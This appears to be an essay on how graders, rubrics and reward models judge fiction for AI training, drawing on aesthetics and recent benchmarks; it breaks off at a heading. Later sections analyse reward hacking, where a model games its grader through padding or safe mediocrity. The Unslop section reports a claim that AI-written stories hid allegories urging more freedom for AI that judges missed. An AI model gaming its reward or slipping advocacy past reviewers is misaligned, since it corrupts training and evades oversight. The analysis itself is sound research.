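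Kant argues that a critic can't prove a judgment of taste by citing a rule. He imagines a man who dislikes a poem and is told that it follows every rule laid down by the best critics. The man will stop his ears, and would sooner believe that the rules are false or don't apply than let them decide for him. (Frank Sibley made a related claim in the twentieth century about words such as "graceful".) Other people's verdicts can't prove the judgment either. A young poet who stops liking his own poem only because his friends dislike it has not yet made a judgment of taste.

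On Kant's view, then, a reward model that gives a story an 8 isn't making a judgment of taste, because it may have felt no pleasure in the story. But training only requires a score that rises when the story gets better, and a score could do that without expressing anyone's pleasure. Kant's view raises a more serious problem for checking the grader. If calling a story beautiful means demanding that everyone agree, and neither a rule nor a vote can show that the demand is justified, then a perfect match with the critics wouldn't show whether the critics were right. Hume would reply that the critics' joint verdict is the standard, so there is no further question of whether it is right.

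### How well graders match readers

Hume's confidence in joint verdicts has some statistical support. Suppose that the scores of two typical judges for the same stories have a correlation of r. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how closely the average of k such judges would match the average of another k judges of the same kind:

panel reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the average correlation between two judges' scores is only 0.3, the reliability is 0.56 for a panel of three and 0.81 for a panel of ten. A panel can therefore give a stable verdict even though any two of its members often disagree. The psychologist Teresa Amabile (1982) found that expert readers agree well when they rank creative prose and poetry, but her method measures the reliability of the whole panel, so individual readers may have agreed less. High reliability means only that another panel of the same kind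 would probably give similar scores. Ten romance fans and ten reviewers could each form a very reliable panel and still put the same books in opposite orders.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu et al., 2026) tests how well existing graders match trained human readers. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, each with a human verdict on which text is better. Twenty language models wrote the texts, which range from poems and fantasy stories to slogans and product reviews. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the texts for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt, so a grader can't do well just by proofreading. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means good enough to publish.

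Most of the graders did badly. Standard reward models, which read a text and output a number, agreed with the human verdict on 52.7% of pairs on average, and prompted LLM judges agreed on 53.9%, where guessing would give 50%. The three reward models that write out their reasoning first averaged about 65% across the English and Chinese pairs. The best of them scored 81.8% on the English pairs, which is the headline figure for this type of model, and 73.3% on the Chinese pairs. The other two scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. Reasoning alone doesn't seem to explain the best result, since the LLM judges that reason at length did no better than those that don't.

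An average near 50% can also result from something other than guessing. OpenAI's o3 chose the annotators' favourite in only 42% of the 600 Chinese pairs, while a guesser would rarely fall below 46%. Its preferences apparently conflicted with the annotators'. Results also varied widely between genres. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80% on English poetry but 34.8% on English scripts, where 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50%.

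The genre figures may be unreliable. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests there were only 11 pairs. Two reward models also have identical scores in seven of the eight English genres, which looks like a copying error. All the judges were models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

The scores also depend on how the pairs were chosen. Ying and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. The first condition is weak because, unless someone gives tied scores, at least two of the three annotators must agree even if all are guessing. The second is stricter. The preferred English texts average 2.91 out of 3 and the rejected ones 1.60, so the typical comparison pairs a publishable text with a predictable or formulaic one. Pairs of good texts that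 divide readers, like Ovid and Tacitus, mostly drop out.

Because of this selection, a perfect grader could get much closer to 100% on these pairs than on random pairs, which makes a score of 53% look worse. For the same reason, 81.8% probably overstates how well the best model would rank two good stories. Ying and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed with one another. The selection rule guarantees only that the average annotator agreed with the verdict at least two-thirds of the time, so the best model may have matched the verdicts more often than a single annotator would, or much less often.

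Length may have affected the results too. Although the benchmark is meant to match texts for length, the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at about 960 and 790, but a grader that simply scored longer texts higher would still have had an advantage.

### Training a grader on Reddit

If graders do badly because they haven't been trained to judge fiction, training should help. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of human-written stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories to a shared prompt and vote for the ones they like. In every pair, the preferred story had clearly more upvotes despite being posted later, so it didn't win just because it had been visible for longer. The pairs were also balanced for length. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on 43,827 such pairs picked the more popular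 story in 78% of the 2,480 test pairs, compared with 73% for the best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Written reasoning again didn't help, and it lowered the accuracy of one kind of trained grader to 72%.

These graders predict popularity on Reddit, where voters can see earlier votes, much as visitors to the Music Lab worlds could see earlier downloads. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that jokes, timing and an author's reputation affect upvotes. When they read 50 pairs closely, they found that the winners often had a twist or surprising humour. In one 50-word winner, a singer takes a bow to thunderous applause, then opens her microphone, pours out the shampoo and washes her hair. A grader that has learned to prefer good jokes like this one has learned something about fiction, though perhaps not what it would need to judge a long tragic novel.

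Upvote totals don't show how often two readers would pick the same story, so there is no human figure to compare with the 78%. But the team did test its grader on new readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the grader picked the best and worst for each prompt. Then 46 crowd workers, 10 to 13 per pair, chose between the two without knowing which one the grader had preferred. They agreed with the grader 56.4% of the time, which is better than chance but a small margin for a choice between the best and worst of 64 stories. Either the grader works less well on AI stories than on human ones, or the readers disagreed with each other too much for any grader to do much better.

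### Professional writers as judges

Tuhin Chakrabarty and his co-authors have run studies with people who are closer to Hume's true judges than crowd workers or Reddit voters are. For *Art or Artifice?* (2024), they asked ten experts in creative writing to assess 48 stories, 12 from the New Yorker and 36 written by language models from 2023. The experts answered 14 yes-or-no questions about each story, such as whether its ending felt natural and earned. The New Yorker stories passed about 85% of these tests, and the models' stories passed between 9% and 30%.

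The experts agreed only moderately on single questions, with a kappa of about 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their total scores for the stories matched better, with a correlation of about 0.69, so they could agree on which stories were better even where they disagreed about why. As Spearman–Brown would predict, adding up many uncertain answers gave a steadier result. When Chakrabarty and his co-authors put the same questions to language models of the time, none of the models' answers correlated positively with the experts'.

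In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and Chien-Sheng Wu trained a grader on professional writers' edits to AI prose. Nine experienced writers then compared texts that the grader had scored. They preferred the text it ranked higher 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than a point. Training on expert judgments therefore seems to work to some extent.

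But what a grader learns from one group of readers may not transfer to another. Fein and colleagues ran their best Reddit-trained grader on five sets of comparisons that Chakrabarty's team had collected, largely of AI-written text. It scored 66.8% on one set and between 47% and 54% on the other four. Collecting comparisons and fitting a grader seems to be doing reasonably well as a universal method, since it gave useful results both times. But the resulting grader isn't universal, because the one trained on Reddit mostly failed to predict the writers' verdicts. These were also all judgments of English prose, a much narrower field than novels, policies and career advice together.

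Experts and ordinary readers may also want different things. In 2025 Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked 159 readers, some of them trained writers, to compare passages by human authors with AI imitations in a blind test. The trained writers strongly preferred the human passages to those from a prompted model, while the other readers were divided. When the researchers further trained a model on the complete works of the author it was imitating, the trained writers preferred the AI passages. So the experts could see a difference that mattered less to other readers, and weren't simply against machine prose. Seeing such differences is roughly what Hume meant by delicacy.

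### The Unslop contest

In 2026 the company Hyperstition held a contest for fiction written entirely by AI. The stories had to be between 500 and 10,000 words. Entrants wrote the prompts and the program that ran the model, and submitted these with the story, but could not write or edit any of the prose. *Machining Friction*, by the entrant rhorst, describes the early rounds. Applicants first had to say what was wrong with AI fiction, propose a fix and show earlier work. The organisers cut a hundred people in one round and more in the next, then paid for the remaining entrants' use of a model. They therefore made the first cuts by judging ideas about fiction, before anyone had to submit a finished story. Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, has archived the entries. His *‘Unslop AI fiction contest’ directory* ("slop" is a common name for low-quality AI output) lists six finalists'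 stories dated 6 June.

"The June", which won an AI fiction contest, opens with a man who receives a medal for preserving feelings, then lies down in the dark and eats the day. *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, a post on the literary blog The Common Reader, reports a critic's first impression that the contest's results aren't slop but, like much human fiction, aren't especially good either. ChatGPT rated the work very highly. Branwen wasn't upset to have spent time on the best entries, and thought some might be worth rereading after careful editing. Three opinions are too few to measure anything. But if chatbots generally rate such stories much more highly than critics do, a model graded by a chatbot would stop being rewarded for improvement well before critics were satisfied.

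The disagreement that followed was about what the stories meant. The opening post of networked's Hacker News discussion, *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, quotes Branwen's claim that many entries are hidden allegories about chatbots, usually with the moral that AI systems deserve more freedom. He says most of the judges didn't notice. His main example is "The Tallyman", in which a supernatural debt collector can take only the exact amount it is owed. Branwen points to the collector's clerk-like voice, which offers help ten thousand times without meaning it, and to the "something near regret" with which it explains that it can't show mercy.

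Other readers reread the story and interpreted it differently. One found no allegory and implied that Branwen had read it in, suggesting that Senator McCarthy would have found communism in half the entries. Another agreed that the Tallyman stands for an AI but couldn't find the moral. Folklore is full of demons bound by strict rules, so a good test would mix AI stories with human ones on similar themes and ask readers who hadn't heard of the theory to interpret them. Until someone does this, Branwen's reading remains unconfirmed, as the verdicts of Sancho's kinsmen were before anyone emptied the cask.

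If he is right, the judges missed the allegories because they read each story on its own. A single story about a rule-bound monster isn't suspicious. The pattern appears only when someone compares many entries, which is one reason Hume asked for comparison as well as delicacy. A grader that scores one story at a time would also miss it, and so would one that compares two stories if both contained the same allegory.

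Lack of variety can also show up within a story. rhorst asked ChatGPT for alternatives to a line from an earlier ChatGPT story, "I am nothing if not a democracy of ghosts". It supplied eleven, including "a congress of whispers" and "a republic of voices", and rhorst thought any of them would have worked just as well. On this view, AI fiction is weak because its sentences, characters and settings could be swapped for others without loss. Most LLM judges would probably mark each of the twelve lines as vivid, and might be right each time.

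Readers may also judge a story differently once they believe a machine wrote it. According to the New Statesman's *art against the machine* (2026), a panel led by the novelist Louise Doughty chose "The Serpent in the Grove" over 7,806 rivals as a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and the story was then alleged to be AI-written. It went on to win the overall prize, according to Slashdot's *Short Story Accused of Being AI-written Goes on to Win*. Its author disputes the accusation and says he used speech-to-text software. Some readers think a story's origin is irrelevant to its quality, so the accusation shouldn't change anyone's opinion of the prose. Others read fiction partly to learn what another person wanted to tell them, so the author's identity is part of what they judge. This dispute is largely irrelevant to a grader used in training, because the same model wrote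 every story it compares, and any penalty for AI authorship applies equally to all of them and cancels out.

### Grading a whole novel

All these tests used short texts. The LitBench stories average 550 words, and even the Unslop word limit was about a tenth of the length of an ordinary novel. Some qualities of a novel, such as whether the ending justifies 400 pages of preparation, hardly exist in texts this short.

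People could not read every draft produced in training. At 250 words a minute, a novel of 100,000 words takes nearly seven hours to read. StepFun's settings for reasoning problems produce 16 answers to each of 256 prompts in a round of training. With the same settings, a round of training on fiction would produce 4,096 novels. Reading them all once would take about 27,000 hours, or some 14 years of full-time work, and training takes hundreds of rounds. A reward model trained on human judgments could replace most of this reading, but people would still have to read enough novels to train and check it.

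*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, proposes reducing the human judge's work by training other AI systems to help. In one example, the judge must evaluate a fantasy novel. One assistant summarises the plot, another checks spelling and grammar, a third traces how the characters develop, and a fourth assesses the flow of the prose. The judge reads their reports, and perhaps some passages of the book, and gives a verdict. A reward model learns to predict such verdicts, and its scores are used to train the AI novelist.

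The assistants need training too, so their work must also be graded. Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling, in which people grade the assistants in the same way, with help from simpler assistants if necessary, until the tasks are easy enough for a person to judge unaided. The scheme relies on each assistant's task being easier than the one it helps people grade. This is plausible for the novel, because most educated people could summarise a plot or follow one character through a book, though few could write a good fantasy novel.

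OpenAI tested part of this idea in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People who had read the books gave only 5% of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7, about the level of an average human summary. Later models are much better and can take in a whole novel at once, so summarising is no longer the main obstacle.

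More seriously, a judge who reads only reports may miss what makes a book good. Summarised, *Madame Bovary* is the story of a bored doctor's wife who has affairs, runs up debts and poisons herself, which could equally describe a very bad novel. The assistant that assesses prose would need a standard of good prose to convey the difference. It learns that standard from people's ratings, so the recursion still ends with someone reading a page and deciding whether it is any good. Leike and colleagues offer a way to spread such decisions over a long book, but Hume's question of who should make them remains. An assistant can report that the brother's betrayal in chapter 30 was prepared in chapter 4, but the judge still has to decide whether that makes it moving or merely neat.

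## Rubrics: can quality be written down as a list of criteria?

A reader who finds the brother's betrayal moving can usually give some of the reasons. A rubric lists reasons like these in advance, as items that a judge can mark one at a time. If the list were complete, the judge would only have to check whether a story has each feature and would need no taste of its own. A rubric also shows people what a grader rewards, which a reward model's single number does not.

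### From a checklist to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that later work often uses as a baseline. The Scale AI team wanted a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, far too many for experts to write. So it gave a language model each question with a reference answer, which stood in for an expert's guidance. The model wrote a list of items, usually seven or eight, and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid).

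The trained model then wrote 16 answers to the question. An LLM judge marked every item as met or not met in each answer, and a program computed the reward:

reward = total weight of the items met / total weight of all the items

Essential items had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. The team worded the pitfalls so that an answer earned credit for avoiding the mistake. Training then used the resulting score like any other.

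One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man whose blood has become dangerously acidic. The first item on its rubric requires the standard formula, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents. Two other items require the advice to give only about 150 milliequivalents in the first four hours and the reason for holding back. A judge who knew little medicine could mark most of this list because the items already contain the expertise, but they also contain any mistakes made in writing them. For example, a chemistry rubric in the same collection requires an explanation of how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word is apparently a garbled "emulsifiers" that the model copied from the question.

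### How a dull story can win

Suppose the prompt asks for a short story about a lighthouse keeper, and the trained model writes two. In "The Visit", a granddaughter rows out to see her grandfather, a lonely keeper. The air smells of salt and tar, he tells her how sad he has been since his wife died, and they watch the sun come up. "The Log" consists of the keeper's nightly entries. Each one records the weather, then "Lamp lit. Two cups washed." One night in November the entry ends "One cup washed", and the log goes on as before.

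A judge marks both stories on five items, using the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards*:

| Item | Weight | "The Visit" | "The Log" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main character is a lighthouse keeper | 1.0 | met | met |
| The ending follows from what came before | 1.0 | met | met |
| The narration describes the keeper's feelings | 0.7 | met | not met |
| The setting appeals to at least three senses | 0.3 | met | not met |
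| The prose avoids repeating phrases | 0.9 | met | not met |
| Reward | 3.9 in all | 3.9 / 3.9 = 1.00 | 2.0 / 3.9 = 0.51 |

"The Visit" is the duller story, but it scores much higher on the rubric. If these were the only answers in the group, their advantages would be +1 and −1, and training would make stories like "The Log" less likely. Yet every item on the list is reasonable advice that a teacher might give beginners. Someone who had read "The Log" could add an item about letting the reader discover a loss without being told, but would probably not think of it from the prompt alone.

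### Where rubric training has worked

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model with 7 billion parameters. Besides the weighted sum, they tried a holistic version, in which the judge sees the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. The holistic version did best. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, its scores were up to 31% higher than those of a model trained on a judge's 1-to-10 ratings without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%. The GPQA-Diamond gain is harder to dismiss, because HealthBench also grades with rubrics and the team used the same judge in training and testing, so the model may have gained there partly by learning what satisfies that judge.

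A second experiment, on HealthBench's own prompts, helps show where the improvement came from. Training on a bare rating scored 23.9%. Letting the judge see a reference answer, without a rubric, raised the score to 31.7%, and using a rubric written without a reference answer raised it to 32.0%, so knowing the answer helped about as much as having a list. A rubric written from the reference answer scored 35.9%, slightly more than the physicians' own rubrics at 34.8%. The importance labels seem to have mattered little, since a version without them scored 38.8% and the full version 37.2%.

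Much of the other evidence also comes from medicine or from instruction-following, where many items are matters of fact, such as whether an answer recommends 150 milliequivalents or stays under 200 words. RubricHub, a collection of about 110,000 automatically generated rubrics, covers several domains, but its headline result is again from HealthBench, where a model with 14 billion parameters scored 69.3 and reportedly beat GPT-5. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that training on lists of instructions raised the average share of items met from 0.756 to 0.795. That gain is small, and it was measured on the same 81 prompts that the experimenters used to choose the best version of the model.

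Even in medicine, the model learns nothing from many rubric items. In one training run described in *RuACT* (2026), about 25% of the items were met by none of the sampled answers, and another 36% were met by all of them. Such items cancel out when the program compares the answers, however heavily the items are weighted.

Researchers at Ant Group and Zhejiang University extended rubrics to more subjective qualities with Rubicon, a model they released in 2025. They assembled more than 10,000 rubrics, including some for emotional expression and for prose that sounds less like a machine's, and reported an average gain of 5.2% on open-ended benchmarks from about 5,000 training examples. They also changed how scores on separate criteria are combined. Under a veto rule, failing one critical item cancels all other credit, so a beautifully written answer with an invented source scores zero. A saturation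 rule reduces the value of extra credit on one dimension past a certain point, so a story can't make up for a missing plot with more imagery.

These rules didn't remove the conflicts between criteria. When Rubicon was trained for strict obedience to instructions and for creativity at the same time, one improved at the expense of the other, so its developers trained it in stages instead. An outside comparison in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that Rubicon did better than its base model on several open-ended benchmarks but worse on two tests of instruction-following, which suggests that the staging only partly worked.

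The best evidence on fiction comes from *Rubric Curriculum RL*, by Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026). When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a fixed rubric, its reward kept climbing, but its stories' win rate against the untrained model's levelled off at 55–65%. They then had a frozen copy of the model compare stories in pairs, one criterion at a time. Every 100 steps they added a criterion and gave it half of the total weight. The win rate rose to about 75% as judged by GPT-5.2, and human readers preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. Written criteria can evidently make fiction better, at least when a small model with much room to improve is writing it. It may have helped that the frozen copy only had to choose which of two stories met a criterion better, not decide whether a story met it.

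### A different rubric is a different measurement

All these results depend on which rubric the judge received. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats a rubric as part of a measuring instrument, so one judge with two rubrics counts as two graders. In the paper's example, a shop accepts electronics returns for 30 days, but a fluent answer tells the customer 60. A judge given only the criteria "helpful, factual, and clear" may score that answer highly. With a rubric that required checking the number against the shop's terms, the same judge would presumably catch the error.

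Roy and colleagues compared six ways of producing general-purpose rubrics, using four collections of human preferences. Each method beat the other five on at least one measure. The rubrics that judges applied most consistently with one another weren't the ones that best predicted which answer people had preferred. Here again, reliability didn't guarantee validity, so a laboratory can't choose a rubric just by checking that its judges agree.

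*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a classifier that predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance from the rubric text alone. This may be partly because answers rarely meet some criteria, so even a fair judge would mark those as unmet more often. But the paper also points to ambiguous wording in the rubric items. Replacing "the setting is vivid" with "the setting appeals to three senses" makes an item easier to mark but also changes what it measures.

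### The philosophical objection

Several philosophers deny that any rewording could fix this. Applied to rubrics, their case runs as follows:

1. A rubric captures quality only if each feature it lists counts the same way wherever it appears.
2. In art and ethics, features don't count the same way everywhere.
3. So no rubric captures quality in art or ethics.

Premise 1 comes from the arithmetic of a weighted sum with positive weights, in which meeting one more item always raises the score. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a statistical model of the kind used for exams, which allows some items to be harder or more revealing than others. The method still applies only when the criteria are "monotone indicators of a shared target", meaning that meeting an item must never be a sign of lower quality. In "The Log", avoiding repetition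 would have been a sign of lower quality.

Frank Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) supports premise 2. Sibley argues that no description of a thing in non-aesthetic terms, however full, can guarantee that a word like "delicate" applies to it. One vase may be delicate because of its pale colours and curving lines, while another with the same sort of colours and lines looks insipid. Someone has to look at the vases and have taste to tell which is delicate.

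A rubric can use aesthetic words, and ask whether the prose is delicate or the ending feels earned. Sibley's argument doesn't show that such items are misleading. But marking them takes the taste that the rubric was supposed to replace, and the ten writing experts in *Art or Artifice?* agreed only moderately on questions of this sort. Whoever writes a rubric therefore faces a trade-off between plainly worded items, which are easy to mark but may miss the quality, and items that name the quality but are hard to mark.

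In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argues that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and he calls such a whole an organic unity. His example is a person's awareness of a beautiful object. The object has little value if nobody sees it, and bare awareness has little value either, but awareness of something beautiful has a great deal. "The Log" works the same way. The sentences "Two cups washed" and "One cup washed" are worthless separately, but the story depends on having both.

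Moore thought that the parts keep their own value in every whole, so a rubric might still work if it included items for combinations. But a rubric of 20 items has 190 pairs, and a judge can mark it in 2²⁰ ways, or just over a million. No one could carefully choose a weight for each. A neural network can learn such interactions from examples, but the result is a reward model, and nobody can read its criteria as a written list.

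Jonathan Dancy's holism of reasons is more radical. It holds that a feature that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason for the opposite. If you lend me a book, I normally have a reason to return it to you. But if I find out that you stole it from the library, Dancy thinks I have no reason to return it to you, not just a weaker one. On this view, a rubric can't assign a fixed weight to "returns what was borrowed".

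Roy and colleagues found a pattern in their preference data that looks like holism. Length, or brevity, can distinguish many pairs of answers, yet people prefer the answer it favors only about half the time. They may like length in some answers and dislike it in others, as Dancy would expect, or they may not care about it, in which case the even split is chance. A procedure in *PReMISE* drops such criteria because they don't point in a consistent direction. If the first explanation is right, the procedure discards something people care about.

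### Replies to the objection

Generalists, who think morality rests on general principles, say Dancy describes the reasons at the wrong level. Roger Crisp distinguishes these everyday reasons from ultimate ones. The ultimate reason to return a book might be that its rightful owner should have it. That reason counts the same way in both cases, and in the second it favours returning the book to the library. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge add that holism doesn't rule out principles, because a principle can include its own exceptions. Even Sibley later accepted that qualities such as wit and elegance generally count in a work's favour, though comic touches may weaken a tragedy.

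The lighthouse rubric can be repaired the same way. "Avoids repeating phrases" could become "avoids repetition that serves no purpose", which "The Log" would pass. The new item probably does count the same way in every work. But a program could check the old item, while the new one needs a judge who can tell what the repetition is for. So the generalists may well be right that criteria of literary quality exist, but that doesn't much help anyone who wants a judge that needs no taste.

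In another generalist argument, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith point out that people learn words such as "fair" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. They conclude that the cases must share some pattern, because otherwise nobody could apply the words consistently. If so, a network trained on examples might learn the pattern too. The argument doesn't show that the pattern is short enough to write down, so it supports reward models more than rubrics.

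Engineers instead write a new rubric for every prompt. Premise 1 is then stronger than necessary, because training compares only answers to the same prompt, and a feature need only count the same way among those answers. This works well for some subjective questions. If a woman with two children and no savings asks whether to retrain as a nurse, her rubric can require the advice to address childcare and lost income, which would be irrelevant to someone else. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics for individual questions beat one generic list, as holism would predict. But a feature can still count differently in two answers to the same prompt, as it did in "The Visit" and "The Log". This is more likely with a request for a story than with a question about a dose, because good stories can differ from each other in many more ways.

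A rubric can also be useful without being right every time. If the less repetitive story is the better one in nine comparisons out of ten, a rubric item against repetition will improve most of what the model writes. It will also penalize the exceptions, which may include some of the best writing, since good writers often break rules deliberately.

A third reply is to drop the weighted sum and keep the rubric as a reminder of what to look at. Sibley thought that critics use features in roughly this way. A critic who mentions the pale colours is helping someone else see that the vase is delicate, not proving it. The success of the holistic version in *Rubrics as Rewards* is consistent with this view, as is a study from the research organisation RAND.

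*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as graders against expert scores. The simplest method put the whole rubric into one prompt and asked for one overall grade. Another split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria. On 235 essays by school pupils, the single prompt was closer to the experts for all five models. GPT-4o's grades differed from the experts' by an average of 11.9% of the scale with the single prompt and 15.5% with the sub-criteria, although for GPT-4.1 the two methods were almost equal. The single prompt also did better for all five models on a test of whether a chatbot had complied with a harmful request. Three administrative assistants who graded some of the essays had an average error of 15.9%, but three people are too few to generalize from.

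The essay result arose partly because the experts had given each essay one overall score, which favored a method that does the same. The team had also fitted the weights of the sub-criteria to artificial essays, which may not have resembled the real ones. Splitting the work did sometimes help. On 48 biology answers that experts had marked against lists of required points, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5% when it checked one point at a time, while GPT-4.1's rose slightly. Gunjal and colleagues also found that rubrics helped small judge models most. A list seems to make up for a weak judge, especially if the items are factual, and to help less as the judge improves.

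Holistic grading therefore depends again on the judge's own sense of quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how sensitive LLM judges are by making small edits to texts, only some of which changed the quality being judged. Judges that averaged 0.945 out of 1 for ignoring the irrelevant edits scored only 0.319 for responding to the relevant ones. A judge like that could read "The Log" with an excellent rubric and still not notice if someone changed the last "one cup" back to "two".

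### Criteria that only rule things out

Sibley allowed one exception to his claim about aesthetic words, which is that some descriptions can guarantee that an aesthetic word does not apply. If a painting consists only of a few bars of very pale blue and grey on a pale fawn ground, nobody needs to see it to know that it isn't garish. That doesn't settle whether the painting is any good. Perhaps rubrics for subjective work should be used only to rule out bad work.

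Most rubrics mainly reward an answer for what it contains, not for what it avoids. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies 12,956 items from rubrics for 500 prompts. About 90% of the weight is for containing something, and less than 9% is for avoiding something. Useful negative items may be harder to write. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfalls, the items that penalize mistakes, from their rubrics, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that a language model struggles to foresee which mistakes an answer will contain.

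Professional editors can at least recognise faults in a text. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy what makes a text slop. They turned the answers into a list of faults, including irrelevance, false claims, repetition, formulaic structure and the wrong tone. Three professional copy-editors then marked these faults in news articles and short answers to questions. Between 64% and 80% of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with passages another had highlighted. But the same editors hardly agreed on whether a text as a whole was slop, with kappas ranging from −0.12 to 0.11, where 0 means chance agreement.

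The overlap figures may overstate the editors' agreement, because someone who highlights most of a page will overlap with anyone. The kappas may understate it, since the editors gave their overall verdicts before marking any faults, and other statistics in the paper show slightly better agreement. Still, two people could see the same fault and differ over how much it matters, which would be a problem for a weighted sum even if every item in it were negative.

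A laboratory could avoid the sum by training only on rejections. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call a check one-sided if its rejections can be trusted but its approvals can't. When a small model checked its own answers to Olympiad mathematics problems, 95.8% of the answers it rejected were wrong, but so were 46.3% of the answers it passed. It caught only an eighth of the wrong answers. Ordinary training would reward every answer that passed, including the wrong ones the model missed.

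The method that Xu and colleagues propose makes rejected answers less probable and doesn't directly reward the others. The size of the penalty depends on how many answers to the same prompt passed. If 4 out of 16 passed, the method applies a quarter of the full penalty. If none passed, it applies no penalty, because there is no indication of which answers should become more probable instead. Averaged over five benchmarks, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 46.9% to 52.9%, compared with 48.9% under standard training.

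These tests were on code, logic and mathematics, where elegant presentation can't make a wrong answer right. Fiction has few faults of that kind. Even stopping mid-sentence isn't always a fault, since Laurence Sterne ended *A Sentimental Journey* that way on purpose. Sibley's exception is too narrow to help here, because his pale painting can't be garish but can still be a masterpiece. For training, though, a check for unfinished endings only has to be right about nearly all the drafts a model actually produces, and very few of those that break off will do so to good effect. The rule against repetition is riskier, because it would have rejected "The Log".

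Even a perfect set of checks for faults would not rank the texts that pass. Most of Ying and colleagues' graders did little better than guess on texts that had already passed a filter for obvious faults.

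## What happens when a model is trained to please its grader

Most of the tests described so far measure how well a grader ranks existing texts. A grader used in training must also stay accurate while a model is trained to maximize its score, and a grader that does well on the tests can still fail to do so. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to break down once a government uses them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target", and reward hacking is an example of this in training.

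### Ranking and searching

Suppose a grader's score for a story is the story's quality plus a random error. The highest-scoring of a hundred stories will probably be good, but the grader will probably also have overrated it. If quality and error are independent and follow the same bell curve, then on average half of the winner's lead in score over a typical story comes from quality. A higher score still means a better story on average, so this kind of error can't explain why training sometimes makes a model worse.

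Graders also make systematic errors. In the texts that a reward model learned from, good answers may happen to be long or neatly formatted. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes how reward models come to treat such features as causes of quality. This does little harm while the grader is scoring ordinary stories. But if padding raises the score, training makes padding more common, and after a few hundred rounds the model may be writing texts unlike any that the grader learned from. Nobody has checked the grader's scores for such texts, and training favours the ones that the grader overrates most. The Reddit-trained grader in *LitBench* may be a mild case, since it predicted votes on human stories much better than it predicted readers' choices between AI stories.

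### When a proxy can't be gamed

Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) that with almost any imperfect grader, some change in a model's behavior would raise its score but lower the true quality of its work. They compare a true reward with a proxy, the measure that training uses in its place. A strategy sets the probability of each action in each situation, which for a language model means the probability of each answer to each prompt. They call the proxy hackable if some switch from one strategy to another raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward.

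The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that add up over time. It also assumes that the available strategies include at least one whose probabilities can all shift slightly in any direction. Under these conditions, an unhackable proxy must rank every available strategy exactly as the true reward does, except in the trivial case where one of the two rewards is the same for every strategy.

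A grader that ranks every answer correctly can still reward worse writing. Suppose a model can write a clumsy story, a competent one or a superb one, with true qualities of 0, 5 and 10. The grader scores them 0, 8 and 10, so it gets the order right but overrates the competent story. A model that takes risks, writing a superb story 60% of the time and a clumsy one 40%, averages 6 for both quality and score. A model that plays safe and always writes the competent story averages 5 for quality and 8 for score. Moving from the first strategy to the second therefore raises the score and makes the writing worse. The general proof uses the same arithmetic. Expected rewards are averages weighted by probability, so unless differences in one reward are always proportional to differences in the other, some small shift in the probabilities raises one average and lowers the other.

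The theorem doesn't show that training will produce the harmful shift. A model that could reliably write superb stories would get the highest score from this grader by doing so. Skalse and colleagues also show that some imperfect proxies are safe if only a finite list of strategies is available. But training adjusts a language model's probabilities in many small steps, so the theorem's main condition fits fairly well. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a nearly correct grader is safe to train on, but it doesn't establish how much goes wrong in practice.

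### The rise and fall of true quality

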